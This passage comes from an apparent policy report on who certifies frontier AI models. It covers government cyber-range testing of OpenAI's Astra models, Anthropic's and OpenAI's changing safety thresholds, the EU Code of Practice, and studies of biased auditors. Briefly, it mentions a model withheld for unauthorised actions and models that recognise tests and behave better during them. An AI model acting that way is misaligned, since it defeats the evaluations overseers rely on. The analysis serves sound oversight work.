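The British institute's access was also fragile. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Some people in Britain feared that only Washington would review frontier models. Anthropic chose which outsiders to let in, and the same day it promised "wide-ranging access" to the organisation that had investigated OpenAI's security incidents.

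On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior US official who gave the reason as "they're American companies" and claimed that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. Kelly mentions no law behind the request.

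If the official was right, the British test of GPT-6 Astra before its release must have come after an American one. But testing second does not guarantee that the British institute will finish before a launch. It finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra in November, four days before that model's launch. If American agencies had needed another week first, the British test would have finished after the launch, even though no one had refused it.

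The administration has a serious argument for testing first: a model that can break into well-defended networks is sensitive, and sending it abroad adds another place it could leak from. The British institute's own incident makes that worry more credible. But the two governments already share far more sensitive intelligence, and the official's stated reason concerned the companies' nationality rather than the risk of a leak.

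On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The November test suggests the report was correct, at least for OpenAI. In under three weeks, the British institute had reportedly lost and regained access to new models from two of the most important developers, without any change to the law in either country.

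### The December test on Zero Energy

The November test used a cyber range called Zero Energy, a complete simulated computer network on which a model can practise an attack. It imitates the systems of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The British institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

The AI Security Institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, contained a weak route that its designers planted for models to find. It had 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

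Zero Energy has no planted route. This makes success more impressive, but it makes failure harder to interpret, because a model that fails may have missed a way in or there may be none. The institute tested three OpenAI models. Two of them found a way in, which shows that one existed and so gives the third model's failure some meaning. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

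| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure in many headlines, and cost about $50. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. The institute had found earlier in the year that giving agents more computing power changes how capable they appear.

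Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The testers disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the AI Security Institute had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first getting into the network. Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the small network offered fewer ways in than most companies' networks do. The institute warns in its own account of the test that the results do not show how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use.

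The result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, a model reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, which is what Zero Energy tests. A model can also reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

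It provides much less evidence about the first. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges but none of the "Elite" ones in tests on real software and hardware. The two findings are compatible, because breaking into a company's network often requires exploiting several modest weaknesses in sequence, and a model can be very good at that without being able to break the best-defended products.

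The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI released the model and its "Critical" rating on 17 November, and the institute published its results on 1 December. For GPT-6 Astra, the institute published almost three months after OpenAI unveiled the model. Customers therefore had no outside confirmation of the rating when they first got either model, although OpenAI could have learned of the GPT-6.2 result before the launch.

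OpenAI told the Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the tested version had, and with extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. This does not show that the test led to these changes, because OpenAI had already given the older Astra its top rating, and the company's own policy determined what that rating required.

Agreeing with a developer that has put itself in the most dangerous category is also a fairly easy test of a certifier's independence. The test would be harder if OpenAI rated a model "High" and the institute thought it was "Critical". The institute could publish its disagreement, but OpenAI could still release the model.

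The institute expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer, but the first strong models to try it solved it every time. This is a problem for any future certifier. Zero Energy can still show that a weaker model is less capable, but not how much better the next Astra is. If a range takes five months to build and a new model arrives every two months, the institute will often be certifying with a test that no longer distinguishes between strong models.

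### The European rule

The European Union requires testing by law but relies on evaluators chosen by the developers. Under its AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply.

In Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories promise that adequately qualified independent external evaluators will test their models, in addition to the company's own testing. A signatory can skip the external test if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

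The Code is not a law, and signing it is voluntary. The Act requires evaluation but allows companies to do it internally, so a company that refuses to sign can try to show compliance another way. A signatory's promise still has some legal weight, because the company follows the Code to demonstrate that it obeys the Act. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these duties on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

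| | UK institute | CAISI | NSA tests under the order | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who offers the model | Developer, voluntarily | Developer, voluntarily | Developer, voluntarily | Signatory must find an outside evaluator, with exceptions |
| What the testers examine | Hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, behaviour | Mainly capabilities and security | Hacking ability | Systemic risks |
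| Who sees the result | Developer and government; public sees some | Developer and government; public reports on US models apparently paused | Government; developers "as appropriate" | Developer and the EU's AI Office |
| Who can stop a release | Developer only | Developer, or Commerce through export controls | The order creates no such power | Developer, or the Commission under the Act |

The European rule makes outside testing harder to skip than any British or American arrangement does. The developer still selects and pays the evaluator, so the evaluator has a reason to keep the developer satisfied. Signatories might also come to use the second exception routinely, because so few people in the field are qualified. But a request from a White House office would not release a signatory from its promise, whereas such a request apparently could release a company from the British arrangements.

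### Whether governments should be the certifier

The simplest argument for a government certifier is that it has no sales to lose, so it lacks a private certifier's reason to approve too early. This holds only to the extent that its access to models is secure. The British institute lost the chance to test Anthropic's models in September, and an institute that wants to keep testing has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. A legal duty on developers to provide access would remove that reason far more thoroughly than a larger budget would.

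Governments also know things that private evaluators don't. The National Cyber Security Centre and the NSA see real attacks, so they can judge whether a simulated network resembles the ones that criminals and foreign states break into. Governments can also classify a test, which keeps developers from training models on it.

Outsiders cannot find mistakes in classified tests. In its account of Zero Energy, the British institute disclosed a setup error that had made its result less impressive, so readers could adjust for it. A similar error in the NSA's classified tests could go unnoticed for years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

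The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, act as third-party assessors. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they do not depend on developers' money. Agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. This arrangement would probably catch technical errors, but it would protect less against political pressure because the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

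The objection best supported by the events of 2026 is that government institutes are subject to political direction. A government, unlike METR, has a public mandate to decide how much risk a country should accept, and legislators can question its agencies, as Budd and Khanna did. But the same chain of command let the White House remove CAISI's leader in four days and halt its reports. Officials with that power can influence verdicts without altering them, because staff can see which verdicts would be unwelcome.

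Congress could make it harder to sideline CAISI quietly by writing its duties into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would do this and raise the centre's funding to $20 million. It also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department, because a department charged with promoting growth may be reluctant to accept findings that a profitable model is dangerous. With a statute in place, a president could still choose a compliant leader.

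Closeness to politicians also has advantages. The British institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government than CAISI. An institute without legal powers needs the attention of people in power. But the British institute's influence depends on personal ties, which the next prime minister may not keep.

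The state is also a customer of AI companies, and sometimes a rival. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to test covered models and, separately, to help federal and local bodies get access to them. The NSA, which would judge how dangerous a hacking model is, has obvious uses for one. It might want to keep such a model restricted to trusted partners, including itself, long after the public could use it safely. While CAISI was testing Anthropic's models, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude. An unfavourable government verdict on a company in that position would be hard to trust, even if the testers had done honest work.

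Testing by a second government would partly remedy bias, because Britain has no contract dispute with Anthropic and no American election to win. Britain has its own interests, such as attracting investment from AI companies, but the two governments are unlikely to share the same bias on every model, and the US government would find it difficult to suppress a result that Britain had published. The British and American institutes have tested models jointly since 2024, so they could start testing on the same day.

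## Criteria that developers and campaigners fixed in advance

A certifier's bias matters less when the certifier has little to decide. Suppose a developer writes in January that it will release a model only if the model refuses at least 99% of 1,000 listed requests for help with biological weapons. In June, its new model refuses 970. A friendly evaluator and a hostile one would both have to report a failure, because the developer fixed the standard before anyone knew which models would meet it.

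A criterion needs four things to work this way:

1. A measurable threshold, so that two people with the same evidence reach the same answer.
2. A named judge, who declares whether a system has met the threshold.
3. A consequence, which settles what happens to the restriction after the judge has ruled.
4. A rule for amendment, which covers who can change the criterion, how much notice they must give, and whether the change applies to a system already in testing.

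Without the fourth, the other three are of little use, because a developer could lower the figure to 95% in June and pass the same model with the same score.

Few published policies come close to fixing clear criteria in advance. All 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on unmeasurable words like "severe". It was also often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

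### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. If a model became able to help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models outgrew the company's ability to protect them.

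Anthropic's early policy required it to test its models at least every three months and to aim for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger level. By Anthropic's own account, it finished one round of tests three days late in the first year, and in one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the buffer.

The second version, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months, dropped the sixfold figure, and replaced tests chosen in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. Doubling a deadline after missing it by three days looks bad, but Anthropic's explanation is plausible. It said that the short interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody knew how to measure the buffer with any confidence.

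The policy changed what Anthropic built. To comply with the third safety level, which it activated in May 2025, the company developed filters that block dangerous questions and answers about biology and chemistry. It did this without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the promise to pause. The new version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures, which are more demanding, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

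Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to the difficulty of measuring risk. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Anthropic also cited a federal government more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and safeguards that one company might be unable to build. It referred to a RAND report that called protection against hackers from the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have nominally kept the promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to reach, and it deserves some credit for admitting the problem.

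The argument that drew the most attention was Anthropic's claim that if one careful developer stops, the least careful ones will set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In the earlier threshold model, a benefit of 1 and a harm of 9 gave a threshold of 90%. If there is a two-thirds chance that a rival will cause the same disaster anyway, the developer's own release adds only 3 to the harm, and its threshold falls to 75%. But the rival's customers would get the benefit too, and if the developer also reduces its benefit by two thirds, the threshold returns to 90%. The argument therefore requires Anthropic's presence among the leaders to do some good that a rival's would not, through safety research or influence on policy. People who think Anthropic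 mostly makes the race faster will not accept that it does this.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word, and some decided that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Someone at Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answered that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The same writer conceded that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise.

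Anthropic probably followed its own procedure, but the procedure is too weak to support a promise of that size. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it does not have to give advance notice.

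### The research threshold after February

Under Version 3.0, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals' systems are already just as dangerous. External review is required only when a risk report covers "highly capable" models and Anthropic has redacted so much that the public could not judge the conclusions.

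Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. It will delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. It will also delay if all its serious competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. The first promise lapses once Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead, which could happen because a reckless rival catches up.

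The definition of "highly capable" therefore matters a great deal, and Anthropic has struggled to settle on one. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, contains the doubling test that METR later applied. The test sets the baseline over at least three generations of models and requires that the trend seem likely to speed up further. In Anthropic's example, if more computing power and better algorithms normally increase the effective scale of training ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase, as much as in two normal years.

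In July, Anthropic also decided how the threshold applies when AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose capabilities normally rise by 10 points a year, a chip shortage would cut that to 5, and AI's contribution to research brings it back to 10. AI has doubled the pace that progress would otherwise have had, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. It reasons that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might simply continue. That seems defensible, especially as a model able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would meet the threshold by a separate route. But Anthropic made this judgement about what the criterion meant when its models were already close to meeting it.

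On 10 November, five days after METR said that the models of mid-July might have crossed the threshold, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's amended securities filing, where the company says the decision rests "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Using forecasts is sensible because a benchmark registers faster research only after the research has happened, but it also makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, and it redacted forecasts of this kind from METR's assessment. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

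Under the 2023 approach, Anthropic would have had to pause if a threshold was met without the required safeguards. The current approach requires it to pursue its own plans for ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. The filing says it is still "evaluating the implications".

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic did more than its policy required. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced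 models so that safety and security could keep up.

This is decent evidence that a developer can act cautiously without a binding rule. The two measures also show what a rule would add. Anyone can check the 14-day wait against a calendar, although it ends on schedule whatever the company learns in that time. The pause on releases depends on safety measures keeping pace, a much vaguer condition, and Anthropic will decide when it has been met. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the company hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still current.

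### OpenAI's framework and the "Critical" rating

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower.

The April 2025 rewrite of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped this scoring of remaining risk and asked whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the danger. It required such safeguards before OpenAI released a model with "High" capabilities. For a "Critical" model, it also required them during development, even if OpenAI never planned to release the model. OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate at that level, so it could end the halt by writing that standard.

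According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the decision. The people who judge whether a system is ready therefore also control the restrictions on it.

In the same update, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

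This amendment rule is better than most, since OpenAI wrote the conditions in advance and cannot use the clause in secret. But OpenAI's standard can fall with that of its least careful serious competitor. If a rival releases a system with safeguards half as strong as OpenAI's, OpenAI need only keep its own somewhat above that level, and a third company with a similar clause could then lower its safeguards too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns of such collective weakening, because several developers measure their own risk against their competitors'.

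The Critical threshold was first used in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI tested its safeguards more rigorously and tightened internal handling of the model, as Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

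OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly that same month. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes stronger protections against harmful hacking by users or by the model, stricter isolation of the model inside the company, and encryption of copies saved during training. The company limited the strongest cyber tools to a smaller group. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it also warned that the safeguards might block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. The rating therefore had practical consequences, some of which fell on customers.

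A model rated "Critical" can still be sold, but the rating shifts the argument from the model to its safeguards. OpenAI's capability threshold is fairly specific, and the British institute's December test supported the rating. The standard for safeguards, "sufficiently minimize", has no number attached. Two honest experts could therefore agree about everything Astra can do but disagree about whether OpenAI should have released it, and the framework would not help them settle it. GPT-6.1, the one Astra model that OpenAI is known to have withheld, fell short on unauthorised behaviour, which is a different problem.

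### Two criteria that name no judge

Campaigners have also written criteria. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform humans at nearly everything. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed the statement.

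The statement is clear that the ban stays until both conditions hold. It also takes the decision away from the developers, which no developer's policy does. But it contains no measure of consensus and names no body to declare one. Suppose 80% of researchers at AI companies think superintelligence would be safe and 40% of academic researchers agree. A survey with equal numbers of each finds 60% support, while one with nine company researchers for every academic finds 76%, so whoever chooses the sample has considerable influence over the result. It is also unclear who counts as "the public", since Americans might support lifting the ban while most of the world opposed it.

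It would be unfair to judge a short public statement as if it were a statute, because precise terms would have reduced the number of signatures, and the first job was to show that many different people wanted a ban. A legislature that adopted the idea could ask national academies of science to judge consensus and hold a referendum on public support. Until someone does this, both sides can claim that the conditions favour them, and in practice the ban would probably last too long. Similarly, The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports Anthropic's view in June 2026 that a meaningful pause needs rules on what would trigger or lift it and on who would oversee it.

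Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave, has the same gap. Claude is supposed to accept human oversight during the current period, and in return Anthropic says it will aim to give the model more autonomy as trust increases. This restriction covers what Claude may do without human approval. Under the constitution, giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back is a further step that calls for extreme caution.

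The text does not specify how much trust is enough or which freedoms would follow, so Anthropic decides by default. Anthropic also earns money from agents that need less supervision, so it may give Claude more autonomy because autonomy is useful, before anyone has decided that Claude deserves it. It could also withhold autonomy that Claude does deserve. That would be a moral concern if Claude's interests matter, as Anthropic thinks they might, and Claude has no way to hold the company to a promise this vague.

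A more definite criterion might allow agents to work for a day without review once they take serious unauthorised actions in fewer than one task in 1,000. If testers see no such action in n independent tasks, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so they would need about 3,000 tasks with no serious unauthorised action. An outside evaluator could run these tests and declare the result. The calculation fails if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, so Anthropic has good reason to be careful about writing such a rule. Anthropic could still publish the kinds of evidence that have led it to extend Claude's permissions so far.

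### Telling a correction from a retreat

Developers wrote these policies when they knew less, so some of the criteria were bound to be wrong. Mowshowitz acknowledges that a company that could never loosen a rule would be foolish to write a strict one. But he expects that developers will rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. He thinks they should honour thresholds even when they believe a particular crossing shouldn't count, and that the bar for changing a rule should be much higher when a decision is pending.

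Anthropic has kept the better public record of its changes, and several of them fit both explanations.

| Change to Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's reason | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: longer interval between tests | Short interval led to rushed testing | It had just missed the old deadline by three days |
| May 2025: more kinds of insider excluded from the third level's security standard | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by outside users was the larger danger | It activated the third level that month |
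| February 2026: promise to pause dropped | Ambiguous thresholds, politics, rivals | Two weeks earlier, it had called ruling out its research threshold "increasingly difficult" |
| April 2026: the Trust gained power to request outside review and approve reviewers | None in the changelog | The change made the policy stricter |
| July 2026: research threshold redefined | The threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize" | The next risk report covered models as of a week later |

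The timing is some evidence of a self-serving retreat, but it becomes weaker evidence as models arrive faster. Suppose that honest corrections and self-serving retreats are equally common, that honest corrections are equally likely at any time, and that 90% of retreats come when a model is near the threshold. If models are near the threshold a quarter of the time, a change made then has a 78% chance of being a retreat. If they are near it 80% of the time, the chance falls to 53%. Anthropic's models were close to the research threshold for most of 2026, so almost any amendment would have looked suspicious.

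The most useful record would come from the developer publishing, for a year after each change to a criterion, every new model's verdict under both the old and new versions. The amendment was harmless if the two verdicts always agree. If a model passes only under the new version, readers will know that its release depended on the change and can decide whether the reason for the change was good enough. This would take little extra work, since the developer would run most of the same tests anyway.

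A developer could also record when staff first proposed the change, how the models then in training scored against the old threshold, and who objected. An engineer's memo from 2024 arguing that the sixfold buffer could not be measured would be much better evidence of honest correction than an explanation written on the day of the amendment. An outside evaluator could read these records in confidence and confirm the order of events.

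Anthropic already keeps some of these records. It publishes a marked-up comparison with most small revisions, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and deadlines of goals that it has completed or changed. One goal, from February 2026, was to get better at finding ways around its own biological and chemical safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The company finished in October, ahead of a January 2027 deadline, and anyone can compare the result with the original goal. Its records are thinner for its biggest change, version 3.0. The changelog entry is two sentences long and refers readers to a blog post, and Anthropic's list of versions in May 2026 offered no marked-up comparison. A complete rewrite is hard to mark up, but Anthropic could have listed the old commitments and what became of each in a page or two.

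Penalties for breaking a policy would make these records more important. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fine gives a published criterion some legal force, but it also gives a developer a reason to promise less, or to amend a promise shortly before breaking it. A minimum notice period for amendments, with no exemption for models already in testing, would make such last-minute changes much harder.

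## Medical examiners and auditors chosen by one side

Someone has to apply even a precise criterion, and AI developers usually choose the evaluator. Nobody knows how much this choice affects the verdicts, because nobody has assigned evaluators to developers at random and compared the results. Researchers have run experiments of this kind with pollution auditors, forensic psychologists and doctors.

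### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures water and air pollution, and sends the readings to the state's pollution control board. The plant chose and paid the auditor, though the scheme had safeguards that looked strict. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no auditor could stay with a plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification.

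Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900.
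3. Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old rules to compare reported pollution with real pollution in both groups.

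| | Plant chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that met the legal limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings that met it, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Auditors chosen by the plants therefore concealed about two thirds of the violations, while assigned auditors concealed about one in seven. (This assumes that auditors rarely reported a clean reading as a dirty one.)

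The false readings clustered just under the legal limit. For airborne dust, auditors chosen by the plants placed 73% of plants just under the limit, while the engineers found only 19% there. Inventing a reading in that range avoided both a penalty and the cost of measuring. Under the old rules, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the cost of taking the samples properly.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that chose them. So the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

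Plants with assigned auditors also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in water pollution and almost entirely among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This pattern makes sense because the board seldom did much about a reading slightly over the limit, but when it found one more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. The estimate depends quite heavily on a few very dirty plants and falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

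The biggest limitation is that the four changes were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant can bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checks the readings, and checks do little if a reputation for leniency still wins business. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise that part. The Gujarat experiment also did not test the central pool alone, so it is not direct evidence for a reform that copies only the pool.

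### Experts who thought they knew who had hired them

Many of the auditors in Gujarat made up numbers. AI evaluators are more likely to be honest people whose judgement is slightly skewed. An experiment on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists is a better guide to how that happens.

Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 of these experts to score the same offenders' files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the set-up. The experts first received free training in two standard tools for assessing how dangerous offenders are. Three weeks later they returned to score three or four files for $400. Before they started, a retired lawyer posing as a lawyer for one side or the other briefed them on the case for about 15 minutes.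 Only four experts guessed that the case was fake.

One of the tools was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, on which a score of 30 or more conventionally marks someone as a psychopath. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the same people about three points higher than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert to mimic the opposing experts in a trial. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large, in that direction, less than 3% of the time.

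The gap was smaller on the other tool, the Static-99, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement. This supports fixing criteria in advance.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* points out that not every expert was biased. But few of the biased ones seem to have known it. When the researchers later sent participants their scores, the participants tended to think that other kinds of expert were the ones vulnerable to bias. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. So an evaluator's sincere claim that a client has no influence on the findings is not much evidence either way.

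Both groups received the same fee whatever scores they gave, so it didn't reward anyone for pleasing the client, though some may have hoped for more work. Fifteen minutes with a friendly lawyer was apparently enough to influence their scores.

The gap in real trials is larger. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* reports that prosecution experts gave scores averaging about 24 and defence experts about 18 to the same people. If being hired produced the same three-point gap in real trials as in the experiment, it would explain half of this difference. Lawyers choosing experts who already agree with them could explain the rest. This estimate is very rough because real experts spend much longer with the lawyers than those in the experiment did. As *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties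 Hire Them?* notes, studies of actual cases cannot separate the two causes.

Later experiments have given less consistent results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and a letter from the defence, the victim's lawyer or the court. Who sent the letter made no statistically significant difference to how credible they rated the allegation, but those who heard from the defence put more weight on evidence against it than those who heard from the victim's lawyer. Half the participants compared the possible explanations in a structured table, a method borrowed from intelligence analysis, but this did not reduce the bias.

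That is only one study, and its main result was barely significant. Still, it suggests that a reader who checks only an evaluator's conclusion could miss bias in what the evaluator chose to emphasise. Similarly, METR admitted that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims in its pilot with four developers.

### A second opinion that nobody had to follow

An unbiased assessor may still change nothing. A large Norwegian trial tested this on people who had been off work for six months.

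In Norway, a patient's own general practitioner (GP) usually decides whether the patient needs sick leave. Patients choose their GP and can switch twice a year. According to *Independent medical evaluation for sick-listed patients*, this means a GP who refuses a certificate may lose the patient, and some GPs avoid the subject to keep the relationship pleasant. The government therefore considered sending everyone who reached six months of leave to a different doctor.

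*What is the effect of independent medical evaluation* (Mæland, Holmås and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of this in one county before the government decided. The national welfare administration employed nine GPs to see patients for up to an hour each and recommend a level of sick leave, which in Norway can be partial. The patient's own GP received the recommendation but still made the decision. The trial compared 1,698 people who were given an appointment with 2,599 who were not. Of those given an appointment, 937 are known to have attended.

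The independent doctors agreed with the patient's GP in 637 of the 930 cases where they recommended a specific level. They recommended less sick leave in 268 cases and more in 25, so they were stricter in about nine in ten disagreements. This is what we would expect if GPs were lenient towards patients who could switch to another GP. However, the welfare administration, which pays for most sick leave, employed the independent doctors, so they may have been too strict. The trial's design gave no way to tell which doctor was right. The second examination also came about three weeks after the GP's latest certificate, and some patients had probably improved by then.

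None of this had a detectable effect on sick leave. People who received an appointment took 1.4 fewer days than the others, a difference well within the range of chance. A saving of more than about six days per person is unlikely, given the published figures. In the 268 cases where the independent doctor recommended less leave, the GPs did not act on the advice.

Mæland and colleagues think the trial would have found an effect if the independent doctor could have overruled the GP, as they say independent doctors can in Australia, Canada and the United States. But that would give the decision to someone who has met the patient once. They would also have preferred to examine people earlier, at 8 to 12 weeks, when a cheap intervention has a better chance of working.

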